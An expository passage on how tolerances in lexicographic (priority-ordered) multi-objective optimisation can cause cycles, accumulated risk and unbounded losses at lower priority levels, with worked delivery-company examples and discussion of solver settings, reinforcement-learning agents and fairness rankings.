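Some people choose without any stages. They compare each new option with the one they have, treat a difference within the tolerance on the top objective as a tie, and break the tie using the next objective. Every swap changes the option they compare against, and there can be far more swaps than priority levels.

Two levels are enough for the loss to grow without limit. Suppose the company has a long list of plans, each with an injury score 10 points higher than the one before and half the lateness. The first plan has an injury score of 100 and a lateness of 50, the second has 110 and 25, and the third has 120 and 12.5. A tolerance of 10 allows every swap to the next plan. After ten swaps the injury score is 200 and lateness is about 0.05. After a hundred swaps the injury score is 1,100. Together the swaps can never save more than the original 50 points of lateness, but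 each one adds another 10 points to the injury score.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied this rule under the name of lexicographic semiorder. He describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than about experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer therefore ignores differences of less than 3 points and picks the more experienced candidate in such cases. To show the problem, Tversky uses three applicants whose scores he gives in units of the threshold, with higher scores being better:

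| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

The rule treats a difference of exactly one unit as a tie, so x beats y and y beats z on experience. But x and z are two units apart on intelligence, so z beats x and the preferences form a cycle. The four delivery plans also form a cycle, with a tolerance of 10. Q beats P, R beats Q and S beats R, but P beats S because their 30-point difference on injuries exceeds the tolerance.

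A company that compared S with P would notice that something had gone wrong. According to Tversky, people rarely notice because they choose in sequence. After replacing one option with a second and the second with a third, they tend to stay with the third, and the original may no longer be available. He gives the example of a car buyer who intends to pay \$2,089 for the simplest model. Power steering brings the price to \$2,167, and the difference seems negligible. A radio adds \$47 and power brakes add \$64. After several more extras the car costs \$2,593, and the buyer may realise that together the extras are not worth \$504, although each seemed worth its price.

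Tversky also tested whether people choose this way. He offered students pairs of gambles from a series of five, running from a 7 in 24 chance of \$5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of \$4.00. From 18 students in a preliminary session, he picked eight who seemed likely to show the pattern. In the main experiment, six of the eight made circular choices, going by the prize when two gambles were neighbours in the series and by the odds when they were far apart. The students were almost certain that their preferences were consistent.

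*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argues that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences is lacking. Tversky chose his participants for the pattern, so his results don't show how common it is. This dispute about human behaviour doesn't affect the circle in the table, which results from arithmetic. A program that follows the rule exactly will make these choices every time.

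Tversky was reluctant to call the rule irrational. He saw it as a shortcut that usually works well if nobody has designed the options to exploit it, as he deliberately did in his experiments. He also repeated the standard warning that someone with circular preferences who will pay a little for each swap can end up with the original option and less money. Such a shortcut is riskier in an optimisation program than in everyday choices, because the program searches all the available options for one that passes the tolerance check and does better on the next objective. If a harmful chain of swaps exists, the search is likely to follow it.

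The circle disappears if the decision maker compares all the options at once. In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) define survivor sets, which are the admissible sets under a fixed reference with the same tolerance at every level. For Tversky's applicants, this method removes x on intelligence and then z on experience, so the employer hires y. For the four plans with a tolerance of 10, it gives Q, as before.

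Even this method's choice can change when the list of options changes. The employer who hires y from all three applicants would have hired x if z had not applied. Or suppose the company reviews its plans once a year, comparing P and Q in the first year, Q and R in the second, and R and S in the third. Each year it correctly measures from the better value of the two, but that reference moves between reviews, and after three reviews the company has S. If P was available throughout, the company has lost 30 points on injuries with a tolerance of 10.

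### Several rules against the same harm

A fixed reference limits the loss on one objective. But people often use several rules to guard against the same kind of harm, and then the total harm can exceed each rule's tolerance even though every reference stays fixed.

Suppose the delivery company puts five road-safety rules at the top of its ranking, covering speed, following distance, braking, driver rest and loading. It allows each rule a 1% chance of being violated on any trip. The chance that a trip violates at least one of them is then at most 5%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities (Boole's inequality). *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this inequality to control systems under uncertainty.

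The true share of trips with a violation depends on how the violations are related. If no two happen on the same trip, it is exactly 5%. If they are independent, it is $1 - 0.99^5$, or 4.9%. If all five always happen together, for instance because an exhausted driver breaks every rule, it is 1%. Over 10,000 trips, the company can expect 500, 490 or 100 trips with a violation, respectively.

The expected number of violations is 500 in all three cases, because averages add up however the events are related. If each violation adds its own harm, the tolerances therefore add up exactly. If the harm is the same whether a trip breaks one rule or five, the sum is only an upper limit, and a crude one when there are many rules. For 100 rules at 1% each, the sum is 100%, while independent violations would affect about 63% of trips.

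Tolerances on different kinds of loss don't add up this way. If a company gives up 10 points on injuries and 10 on lateness, the two can't be combined into a single loss of 20. So before summing, someone has to work out which levels protect the same thing, and the names of the rules may not make this clear. In the example, the "driver rest" rule prevents crashes, though its name might suggest a rule about working conditions.

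Aircraft engineers start with a limit on the total risk and divide it among the possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so an equal share for each is one in a billion hours. If each condition were allowed the whole target, the total could reach one accident per 100,000 hours. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) likewise divides a total risk limit among the constraints, but the shares need not be equal.

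With a moving reference, the total for several rules grows even faster. Suppose the company's five rules can all start at zero violations, with a performance target at level six, and each stage has a tolerance of 1 percentage point, which it may add to the chance of violating every rule above it. Five stages follow the top rule, so its chance of violation can reach 5%. The chances for the rules below it can reach 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%. In total, violations can occur on up to 15% of trips, three times as many as with fixed references.

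## Absolute and relative tolerances

The delivery company's tolerance of 10 on injuries could mean 10 points or 10%. Its lowest injury score is 100, so the limit is 110 either way. A fixed threshold of 110 has the same effect, so the company chooses plan Q in all three cases.

Suppose safer vans halve every plan's injury score, so that P scores 50, Q 55, R 60 and S 65, and nothing else changes. The three versions now lead to three different plans.

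| Tolerance | Limit on injuries | Plans allowed | Choice | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | P, Q | Q | 55 |
| 10 points | 60 | P, Q, R | R | 60 |
| Threshold of 110 | 110 | P, Q, R, S | S | 65 |

An absolute tolerance allows a loss of $\delta_i$ whatever the best value $z_i$ is, while a relative tolerance allows a fraction $\rho_i$ of the best value. A threshold $t_i$ is a goal-programming target under another name. With an absolute tolerance, a relative tolerance and a threshold, the limits are

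$$f_i(x) \le z_i + \delta_i, \qquad f_i(x) \le z_i + \rho_i |z_i|, \qquad f_i(x) \le \max(t_i, z_i).$$

The absolute value bars around $z_i$ matter when the best value is negative, for example when a company enters a profit of 200 as a loss of −200. A 10% tolerance should then allow anything up to −180. Without the bars, the limit would be −220, which no option can reach. Gurobi's manual entry for its relative tolerance, *ObjNRelTol*, includes the bars.

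In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu write out all three forms for a learning agent that maximises rewards. The agent estimates $Q_i(s,a)$, the total reward on objective $i$ that it can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Let $M_i(s)$ be the highest such estimate among the actions that the higher objectives have left. In each situation, the agent keeps the actions that satisfy

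- $\min(Q_i(s,a),\, t_i) = \min(M_i(s),\, t_i)$ with a threshold,
- $Q_i(s,a) \ge M_i(s) - \delta_i$ with an absolute tolerance,
- $Q_i(s,a) \ge (1-\rho_i)\, M_i(s)$ with a relative one.

These conditions apply to single decisions, so the loss over a whole task can be much larger than the tolerance. Skalse and colleagues proved this for the absolute form.

### Earlier uses of the relative form

Tercan and Prabhu add that no previous work had proposed the relative form, and that they include it only for completeness. Their first claim can be true only of the family of learning algorithms they study, because Osyczka's percentage version dates from 1984 and commercial solvers have the same option. In a worked example, FICO's *Preemptive Goal Programming Using Objective Functions* gives one objective an absolute tolerance of 4 units above its minimum of 51.1 and another a relative tolerance of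 20% below its maximum of 141.9. IBM's *Specifying multiple objective problems* describes a relative tolerance for the CPLEX solver, and AIMMS illustrates it with a setting of 0.1, which keeps total distance within 10% of its optimum.

*Lexicographically Ordered Multi-Objective Clustering* (Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) also uses a relative tolerance, for sorting items into groups. It gives each objective a factor. An objective to be minimised may be at most that factor times its value in the best clustering under strict order. A factor of 1 therefore allows no worsening, and a factor of 3 is a relative tolerance of 200%. For an objective to be maximised, a factor of 0.5 lets the score fall to half its value in that clustering.

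Galhotra and colleagues' algorithm, Zeus, takes the objectives in order and adjusts the groups for each one. If the result breaks a limit, Zeus tries to repair it by moving one item at a time. They prove guarantees for three pairs of objectives. In each pair, the second objective is to choose a fixed number of centres to minimise the largest distance between an item and its centre.

| Top objective | Result for the top objective | Largest distance, compared with the optimum |
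|---|---|---|
| As many items as possible share a group with a neighbour | Optimal | At most 3 times |
| Each member of a minority shares a group with a matched neighbour from the majority | Optimal | At most 3 times |
| Every group has an equal share of experts | Optimal | At most 10 times |

The factor of 3 comes from adding two distances. The top objective requires Zeus to keep some items together. Each of these lies within one optimal distance of the item it must stay with, which lies within two optimal distances of a centre. For the experts, the corresponding sum is 8 plus 2.

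The factors of 3 and 10 cover the difference between what Zeus can compute and the true optimum. No fast method can guarantee less than twice the optimal distance unless a large class of hard problems turns out to be easy. The factors have little to do with concessions, since the top objective has a factor of 1 and gives up nothing, and the second has no objective below it that could benefit from its tolerance.

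In one experiment, Galhotra and colleagues allowed the top objective to worsen. On data from a social network, they lowered the first factor from 1 to 0.5, so that the share of women grouped with a matched male neighbour could fall to half its optimum, and the second from 3 to 2, which demanded shorter distances. The largest distance improved to close to that of a method that considers distance alone, and Zeus still did better than that method on matching. But because they loosened the first factor and tightened the second at the same time, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

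### Changes of unit and added constants

Changing an objective's units should not change the decision, but it can under an absolute tolerance if the tolerance isn't converted too. If the company tolerates 10 minutes of lateness and a programmer converts the model to hours but leaves the tolerance at 10, the company now tolerates 600 minutes. A relative tolerance doesn't need converting. Multiplying every loss by a positive number $c$ also multiplies the best value $z$ and the allowance $\rho|z|$ by $c$, so the same options pass.

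Adding a positive constant to the cost loosens a relative tolerance but doesn't affect an absolute one. Suppose the cheapest plan costs 100, and the accountants then include a rent of 900 that the company pays under every plan. The differences in cost between plans stay the same, and an absolute tolerance of 10 still allows an extra cost of 10. But a tolerance of 10% now allows 100 instead of 10, because the minimum cost has risen to 1,000.

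| Form | Different units | Constant added to every loss | Best value changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Modeller must convert $\delta$ | Same options pass | Limit moves by the same amount |
| Relative | Same options pass | Allowance grows or shrinks | Limit moves in proportion |
| Threshold | Modeller must convert $t$ | Modeller must shift $t$ | Limit stays, unless the best value is above it |

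The effect of a relative tolerance depends on whether the objective counts successes or failures. Suppose the safest plan completes 99.9999% of trips without a violation. A relative tolerance of 10% on safe trips lets that share fall to about 90%, so one trip in ten may have a violation. The same tolerance on trips with a violation lets them rise only from 1 to 1.1 per million. Maximising safe trips and minimising trips with a violation are the same objective, so "a 10% tolerance on safety" could mean either.

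A relative tolerance makes sense only if zero on the scale means none of the thing that matters. Counts of injuries and distances in kilometres have such a zero, but many scores do not, including rewards a programmer has made up for a learning agent.

Invariance isn't always desirable. If the safer vans halve every injury score, the numbers are the same as if the original injuries were counted in pairs, so a relative tolerance leads to plan Q in both cases. This is right if only the units changed, but if injuries really fell, a company might have wanted to keep its tolerance at 10 points.

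### A rule about violations

For a safety rule, the loss might be the probability that a trip violates it. The next table gives the highest probability each form of tolerance allows, depending on how safe the safest plan is.

| Lowest achievable probability | Absolute tolerance of 0.001 | Relative tolerance of 10% | Threshold of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001001 | 0.0000011 | 0.001 |
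| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.22 | 0.2 |

If the safest plan has a risk of one in a million, an absolute tolerance of 0.001 allows a thousandfold rise. According to Gurobi, its default absolute tolerance is 0.000001, which is enough to double that risk. Counting violations per million trips instead would avoid the problem, because the default would then allow only an extra millionth of a violation per million trips.

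When the lowest achievable risk is one in a million, the relative tolerance allows almost no extra risk, and when it is zero, the tolerance allows none. If some plan has zero risk, every plan with any risk is therefore excluded, and the company returns to strict priority order at that level.

When the lowest achievable loss is 0.2, meaning even the safest plan violates the rule on one trip in five, the relative tolerance allows another 20,000 violations per million trips. When the lowest loss is one in a million, it allows one more violation per ten million trips. Because the allowance is a fraction of the loss, it is largest where safety is worst. With a threshold, the hidden tolerance is the gap between the threshold and the best value, so it shrinks as the best value gets worse.

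The relative form still has advantages. Under it, a company can never multiply a risk it has worked hard to make tiny. It also leaves some choice in bad conditions. In a snowstorm, the risks of different routes may differ by several percentage points, so an absolute tolerance of 0.001 would usually admit only the safest route, even if another is much faster and proportionally only slightly more dangerous.

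If every violation does the same harm, raising the risk of a violation by 0.02 is 20 times as bad as raising it by 0.001, whatever the starting risk. An absolute tolerance or a threshold limits that extra harm directly. For a safety rule, a relative tolerance works better as an additional check, to stop a small risk from growing many times over.

### When a user sets both

A company could require each plan to pass both an absolute and a relative limit. Some solvers instead accept a solution that passes either one. When a Gurobi user sets both tolerances on a model with integer variables, the solver applies the looser of the two. Gurobi's slides *Hidden Gems* give the allowance as $\max(\rho|z|, \delta)$. Google's OR-Tools also accepts a solution that satisfies only one of the two tolerances, according to its manual page *operations_research::math_opt::ModelSolveParameters::ObjectiveParameters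 Struct Reference*.

HiGHS, another solver, takes the stricter limit. For a loss with a minimum of zero or more, HiGHS's *Further features* gives it as

$$f(x) \le \min(z + \delta,\; z(1+\rho)).$$

With an absolute tolerance of 0.001 and a relative tolerance of 10% on the safety rule, the two approaches give these limits:

| Lowest achievable probability | Looser of the two | Stricter of the two |
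|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001001 | 0.0000011 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.201 |

The looser rule allows both the thousandfold rise at the low end and the extra 20,000 violations per million trips at the high end. Under this rule, adding a relative tolerance as a second safeguard can therefore only weaken the first. The stricter rule prevents both, but it allows no loss when the best value is zero.

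Zero also has a different meaning under the two rules. In Gurobi, the relative tolerance is zero by default, and the absolute tolerance then sets the limit. In HiGHS, a relative tolerance of zero makes the second limit equal to $z$, so the level has no tolerance even if the absolute tolerance is 10. To switch off either tolerance in HiGHS, the user has to enter a negative number. A model copied from Gurobi to HiGHS with the same settings could therefore go from a generous tolerance to none.

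A Gurobi user who wants the stricter limit can get it by optimising the top objective alone, calculating both allowances, and then entering the smaller one as the absolute tolerance, with the relative tolerance set to zero.

Gurobi also uses the largest allowance when several objectives share a priority level, and applies it to their weighted sum. In Gurobi's example, two objectives share the top level, and their best weighted sum is 10. One has a relative tolerance of 10% and an absolute tolerance of 0, and the other has 5% and 1. The four possible allowances are 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the sum may worsen by up to 1. If a company puts a safety rule with no tolerance on the same level as a comfort target with a tolerance of 5, the weighted sum may worsen by up to 5, and all of that loss could fall on safety.

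### One setting for many situations

A modeller usually chooses a tolerance once and applies it in situations with very different best values. Tercan and Prabhu use a maze to show how absolute and relative tolerances can each fail. The agent earns a reward only when it reaches the goal, and the reward shrinks with every step. Four rows of bad tiles lie across the direct path. The first and last rows carry a high penalty, and the middle two carry a lower one. Avoiding each row takes two extra steps, so a natural policy is to go around the first and last rows and straight through the middle two.

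Suppose the reward is 100 and each further step multiplies it by 0.9. The values at the four decisions are then as follows.

| Row ahead | Value of going straight | Value of going around | Loss | Loss in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high penalty | 38.7 | 31.4 | 7.4 | 19% |
| 2, low penalty | 47.8 | 38.7 | 9.1 | 19% |
| 3, low penalty | 72.9 | 59.0 | 13.9 | 19% |
| 4, high penalty | 90.0 | 72.9 | 17.1 | 19% |

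No single absolute tolerance, relative tolerance or threshold produces the natural policy. The second objective is to avoid bad tiles, so the agent takes every detour it is allowed. An absolute tolerance must be at least 17.1 to allow the detour around row 4, but this also allows the detours around rows 2 and 3. A relative tolerance allows all four detours or none, since each reduces the first objective's value by 19%. A threshold must be 31.4 or lower to allow the first detour, and it then allows every later detour too, since they are all worth more than 31.4.

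With a relative tolerance, the agent can also wander indefinitely if the second objective gives it no reason to finish. The agent measures each detour from its current situation, so a tolerance that permits one detour of two steps permits another afterwards, and no single decision exceeds the tolerance.

In *Enhancing Multi-Objective Machine Learning with an Optimized Lexicographic Approach*, Fernandes and Medeiros prefer relative tolerances because objectives can have very different numerical scales. They trained a small neural network to classify images, with prediction error (measured as cross-entropy) as the top objective and the size of the network's weights as the second. They repeated the training on four datasets, with about 30 tolerances for each.

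For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network classified 96% of images correctly with tolerances below 20.25, but only 9% with tolerances above 24. These tolerances are multiples of the best error, so 24 means 2,400%. The failed networks had an error of 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, which is the error of a network that gives all ten digits equal probability. A network with all its weights at zero does this. The tolerance had therefore become large enough to allow a network that had learned nothing, and that network was also the best possible one for the second objective.

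This explains why the safe range differs between datasets. If the best error is $z$, the useless network becomes admissible when $z(1+\rho)$ reaches 2.30. That happens at a tolerance of about 22 for MNIST, where the best error is about 0.1, and at about 5.6 for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images where the best error is about 0.35. Fernandes and Medeiros saw accuracy on FashionMNIST collapse above 5.2. A tolerance of 20 would have ruined the FashionMNIST classifier without harming the MNIST one, although both networks had the same structure and the same two objectives. The calculation fails for their chest X-ray images, where it predicts a collapse at about 5 but they report one above 18.

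Fernandes and Medeiros conclude that each dataset needs its own tolerance. To find it, they rescale the two losses, average them and pick the tolerance with the lowest average. This amounts to a weighted sum with equal weights, which a ranking is supposed to make unnecessary. For the digits, their method picks 23.53, just below the point where accuracy collapses. Results in that range varied irregularly from one tolerance to the next, so accuracy might have collapsed in another training run with the same setting.

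## How a tolerance at the top upsets the third level and below

With a fixed reference, the first two objectives can each lose no more than their own tolerance compared with the strict solution, but from the third level down the loss can be of any size. For example, a company that sets a tolerance of 1 on every objective will lose at most 1 point on each of the first two, but could lose far more than 1 point on the third.

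Suppose the delivery company ranks injuries, lateness and energy use in that order, and has two plans.

| Plan | Injuries | Lateness | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 100 |

Under strict order the company takes A, which has fewer injuries. If it allows a tolerance of 1 on each objective, both plans pass the first stage. The lowest lateness is 0, so the limit at the second stage is 1, and A drops out because its lateness is 10. The company then takes B, which is worse than A by 1 on injuries, better by 10 on lateness and worse by 100 on energy. It would take B even if B's energy score were a million, because B is the only plan left at the third stage.

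### Why the second level is safe

Let $S_i^0$ and $z_i^0$ be the admissible sets and best values under strict order, and let $S_i$ and $z_i$ be the same things with tolerances. A tolerance on the top objective only adds options, so $z_2 \le z_2^0$, and the final choice $x$ satisfies

$$f_2(x) \le z_2 + \delta_2 \le z_2^0 + \delta_2.$$

Lateness can end up at most $\delta_2$ above its strict value, and it may end up far below it.

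This argument fails at the third level because $S_2$ need not contain $S_2^0$. The top tolerance admits options with more injuries, and some of these may have less lateness. If so, $z_2$ falls, and so does the limit on lateness. In the example, the best lateness falls from 10 to 0, and the new limit excludes the plan chosen under strict order.

The strict solution is still allowed after the second stage if $z_2^0 - z_2 \le \delta_2$, that is, if the best lateness falls by no more than the tolerance on lateness. The lowest energy score at the third stage is then no higher than the strict solution's. Likewise, the best value at any lower level is no worse than the strict one as long as the best value at each level above it has improved on the strict one by no more than that level's tolerance. A large gain at the second level therefore means that the third may end up worse than in the strict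 solution.

In the example, the company would have chosen A if the tolerance on lateness had been 10, because both plans would have reached the third stage, where A wins on energy. A larger tolerance on injuries can have the same effect. Suppose there is also a plan C, with scores of 2, 0 and 0, and the tolerance on lateness is still 1.

| Tolerance on injuries | Plans left after the second stage | Choice | Energy |
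|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | 0 |
| 1 | B | B | 100 |
| 2 | B, C | C | 0 |

Reducing the tolerance from 2 to 1 is safer for injuries but much worse for energy, so a company that saw no harm to energy at 2 can't assume there will be none at 1.

If the company ranked seven more objectives below energy, B could do badly on all of them too. A tolerance of 1 at the top of this ten-level ranking could then lead to unlimited losses on the lowest eight levels.

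Someone who accepts the ranking can fairly defend choosing B if the lower levels are matters of convenience. Lateness outranks energy, so a gain of 10 on lateness justifies any loss on energy, and B is the better plan once the company has agreed to overlook 1 point of injuries. The defence is weaker when the company ranks several safety rules, because the third level may then be the risk of fire, and nobody who approved a small tolerance on injuries agreed to an unlimited rise in that risk.

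### Two protected rewards in a learning agent

The same split between the second and third levels appears in the learning algorithms that apply a tolerance $\tau$ to each decision. Skalse and colleagues show that, after enough learning, the first and second rewards each fall short of what a strictly lexicographic policy would earn by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, plus an error that shrinks to zero.

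The paper only sketches the proof for the second reward, but the reasoning is similar to the argument about lateness. The tolerance doesn't affect what the agent learns about the first reward, so those estimates become accurate. From then on, the actions the agent considers for the second reward include every action strict order would allow. Its estimates of the second reward therefore end up at least as high as the strict values, and it gives up at most $\tau$ of that reward at each decision.

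Skalse and colleagues say that this result doesn't extend to the third reward without further assumptions. The tolerance may lead the agent to do better on the second reward by taking an action that strict order would have ruled out. Nothing is known about how that action does on the third reward or any below it.

If the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions, the agent learns a strictly lexicographic policy, and every level is safe. As printed, this condition rules out exact ties, and without ties the lower rewards would never matter. But the proof also works if ties are allowed and the tolerance is smaller than every nonzero gap. Skalse and colleagues call the condition "quite strong", since a programmer usually can't know the gaps in advance. With a tolerance this small, the agent also can never trade a little of the first reward for a lot of the second.

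### Rankings that put the worst-off first

Much of the research on this problem comes from work on fairness, where the decision maker sorts the groups' results under each option instead of fixing a list of objectives. The top priority is whichever group does worst, the second is whichever group does second worst, and so on, so different groups can hold the top priority under different options.

*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to error rates and gives an example with three groups and two classifiers. The gap between the classifiers is 0.2 percentage points here, but it can be as small as one likes.

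| Classifier | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Second | 50.2% | 0% | 50% |
| Each used half the time | 50.1% | 25% | 25% |

The developer may also pick a classifier at random for each case, with any probabilities. Strict priority order allows only the first classifier, because any use of the second raises the highest error above 50%. The sorted errors are then 50%, 50% and 0%. If the developer allows a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, so that the highest error can reach 50.1%, the second classifier can handle up to half the cases. An even split gives the lowest possible second-highest error, 25%, but raises the third-highest error from 0% to 25%. Diana and colleagues add that the effects compound when there are more than three groups.

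The paper responds by changing the definition of an approximately fair model. A model now qualifies if it meets the requirements for at least one choice of small tolerances, so the first classifier and the even split both qualify. The new definition can be used when the developer can only estimate the error rates, but it does not limit the rise in the third error.

Sorting limits how large the third-highest error can get, because it can't exceed the second-highest, which stays within its tolerance of the strict value. In this example, the third error therefore can't go much above 50%. A fixed list of objectives has no such limit, so plan B's energy score could be a million.

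*Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (Henzinger, Peale and colleagues, 2022) gives an even simpler example of sensitivity, with two groups and benefits instead of errors. One option gives the groups 0 and 1, and the other gives them 0.01 each. Strict order selects the second option, since its worst-off group gets 0.01 instead of nothing. A tolerance of 0.01 allows the first, in which the better-off group gets 100 times as much. Henzinger and colleagues note that someone who considers differences below 0.05 insignificant might prefer that option. When there are only two levels, a change this big can only be an improvement at the second, which is what people want from a tolerance, but if there is a third level, it can get much worse.

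### Whether smaller tolerances solve the problem

One remedy is to make the tolerances very small. This always works with a finite list of plans, because any tolerance below the smallest non-zero gap between scores gives the strict solution. In the first example, a tolerance of 0.5 on injuries would have excluded B. With continuous choices there may be no smallest gap, so whether the remedy works depends on the shape of the set of options.

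*Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) studies which sets respond well to smaller tolerances. Higher scores are better, and each option's scores are sorted from the smallest up. For example, the paper compares three options with scores of (5, 2, 4), (2, 6, 3) and (8, 7, 1). The third loses because its smallest score is 1. The other two tie at 2, and the first wins because its second-smallest score is 4 instead of 3. The paper calls the winner the lexicographic maximum.

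Their stage-by-stage method finds, at stage $k$, an option whose $k$-th smallest score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available. Later stages may not reduce the scores that earlier stages reached. Write $\sigma_k(x)$ for the $k$-th smallest score of option $x$, and $x^*$ for the lexicographic maximum. A set of options is lexicographically stable if, for every $\delta > 0$, there is a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that every possible result $\hat x$ of the method satisfies

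$$\sigma_k(x^*) - \sigma_k(\hat x) < \delta \quad \text{for every } k.$$

In a stable set, the decision maker can get as close as they like to the strict value at every level by choosing a small enough tolerance. If the set is unstable, some level can stay far from its strict value however small the tolerance is.

Abernethy and colleagues prove that every convex polytope is stable. A convex polytope is a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners, such as a line segment, a triangle or a cube. The possible scores in a linear optimisation problem form a polytope if they are bounded. The average scores a company can achieve by choosing at random among a finite number of plans also form a polytope.

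The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the tolerance shrinks to zero but the results stay away from $x^*$. Some of the results must then close in on another point of the polytope, $\hat x$. Let the $k$-th score be the first on which $\hat x$ and $x^*$ differ. Since $x^*$ is better on that score, the $k$-th score at $\hat x$ could be improved without changing the earlier ones. In a polytope, the best available score can't drop suddenly when the earlier scores change slightly, so a clearly better $k$-th score was also available near $\hat x$. But the method must come within the tolerance of the best available score, so its results can't stay near $\hat x$ as the tolerance shrinks to zero.

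The result also holds for a fixed ranking. In a linear problem, the best value at each level is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the limits on the levels above, so it approaches its strict value as the tolerances shrink to zero.

### Sets where no tolerance is small enough

Curved sets can behave differently, even if they are convex, meaning that they contain every point on the line between any two of their points. Abernethy and colleagues give an example with three scores, where $x_1$ lies between −1 and 0, $x_2$ and $x_3$ lie between 0 and 1, and

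$$x_2^2 \le -x_1(1 - x_3).$$

The highest possible value of $x_1$ is 0. At that value, $x_2$ must be 0 and $x_3$ can be as high as 1, so the lexicographic maximum is (0, 0, 1). But for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the method may return $(-\varepsilon^2, \varepsilon/2, 3/4)$. As the tolerance shrinks, the first two scores approach 0, but the third stays at 3/4 instead of approaching 1.

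With a fixed ranking of $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$, the same set gives an even worse result. Suppose the first two levels each have a tolerance of $\delta$. Once $x_1$ may fall to $-\delta$, the second score can reach $\sqrt{\delta}$, though only if the third is 0. The second stage then requires $x_2$ to be at least $\sqrt{\delta} - \delta$, so the third score can be at most

$$1 - \frac{(\sqrt{\delta} - \delta)^2}{\delta} = 2\sqrt{\delta} - \delta.$$

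With a tolerance of 0.0001, the third score is about 0.02, compared with 1 under strict order. The score gets worse as the tolerance shrinks, falling towards 0, but jumps to 1 when the tolerance is exactly zero.

The square root causes this, as it did for the depot on the road. Here it makes the gain at the second level much larger than that level's tolerance, so the strict solution is ruled out. Problems with quadratic costs often have curved sets of outcomes, so the guarantee for polytopes doesn't cover them. Some of these sets may still be stable, because being a polytope is sufficient but not necessary for stability.

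A set made only of straight lines can also be unstable if it isn't convex. Abernethy and colleagues construct one from two line segments that meet at a point. Their version has at least eight scores, but three are enough to show the instability:

- The good segment runs from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0.5).
- The bad segment runs from (0, 0, 0.5) to (−0.5, 0.25, 0.5).

The lexicographic maximum is (0, 0, 1), at one end of the good segment. Suppose the first score has a tolerance of 0.01 and the second has none. The best second score allowed is then 0.005, on the bad segment, and the method returns (−0.01, 0.005, 0.5). Compared with the lexicographic maximum, the second score is 0.005 higher and the third is 0.5 lower. If the tolerance on the first score were a millionth, the second score would gain only half a millionth, but the third would still lose 0.5. A tolerance on the second score at least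 half as large as the one on the first would prevent this, because the lexicographic maximum would still be allowed after the second stage.

Abernethy and colleagues point out that this is a stronger instability than the one Diana and colleagues found. Here a single set causes instability at every tolerance, whereas in the classifier example someone has to choose the classifiers to suit the tolerance.

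### Two scores that converge quickly

The stages can be avoided altogether by minimising a single function that gives most weight to the smallest scores. Abernethy and colleagues analyse the exponential loss,

$$L_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-c x_i},$$

where $n$ is the number of scores. When $c$ is large, the smallest score contributes by far the largest term, so minimising the sum mostly means raising that score. They prove that the minimiser approaches the lexicographic maximum as $c$ grows, provided the set is stable. On their original two-segment set, with eight or more scores, the largest score stays at least 0.5 too low for every $c$ from 2 upwards.

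The two smallest scores are never more than $(\ln n)/c$ below their strict values, whether or not the set is stable. The proof for the second-smallest again uses the fact that relaxing the first score only adds options. From the third-smallest score on, convergence to the strict value can be arbitrarily slow, even on a line segment.

For example, take the segment from (0.0004, 0.0004, 1) to (0, 2/3, 2/3). The first end is the lexicographic maximum, by a margin of 0.0004 on the smallest score. With $c = 10$, the two smallest scores can be at most 0.11 too low. But the exponential loss is smallest at the other end, where the largest score is a third lower than it should be, because the second score's gain of about 0.67 outweighs the first score's loss of 0.0004. A large enough $c$ would correct this, but the smaller the margin on the first score, the larger $c$ must be.

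### Stable sets that still react strongly

Stability guarantees that a small enough tolerance exists, but the chosen tolerance may still be too large. Suppose three losses have a fixed ranking and the options form the segment from (0, 1, 0) to $(\varepsilon, 0, 1)$. Moving a fraction $t$ along the segment gives losses of $t\varepsilon$, $1-t$ and $t$. Strict order selects the first endpoint. A tolerance of $\delta_1$ on the top level allows a move of up to $t = \delta_1/\varepsilon$, and the method makes the whole move because it reduces the second loss. The results below use $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and no tolerance on the second level.

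| Tolerance at level 1 | Loss at level 1 | Loss at level 2 | Loss at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

A line segment is a polytope, so this set is stable, and the loss at the third level shrinks smoothly to zero as the tolerance does. But the third level loses 1,000 units for each unit of tolerance at the top, so a top-level tolerance of 0.001 moves the third level from its best possible value to its worst. Giving the second level a tolerance of 0.001 as well only reduces the third level's loss to 0.999.

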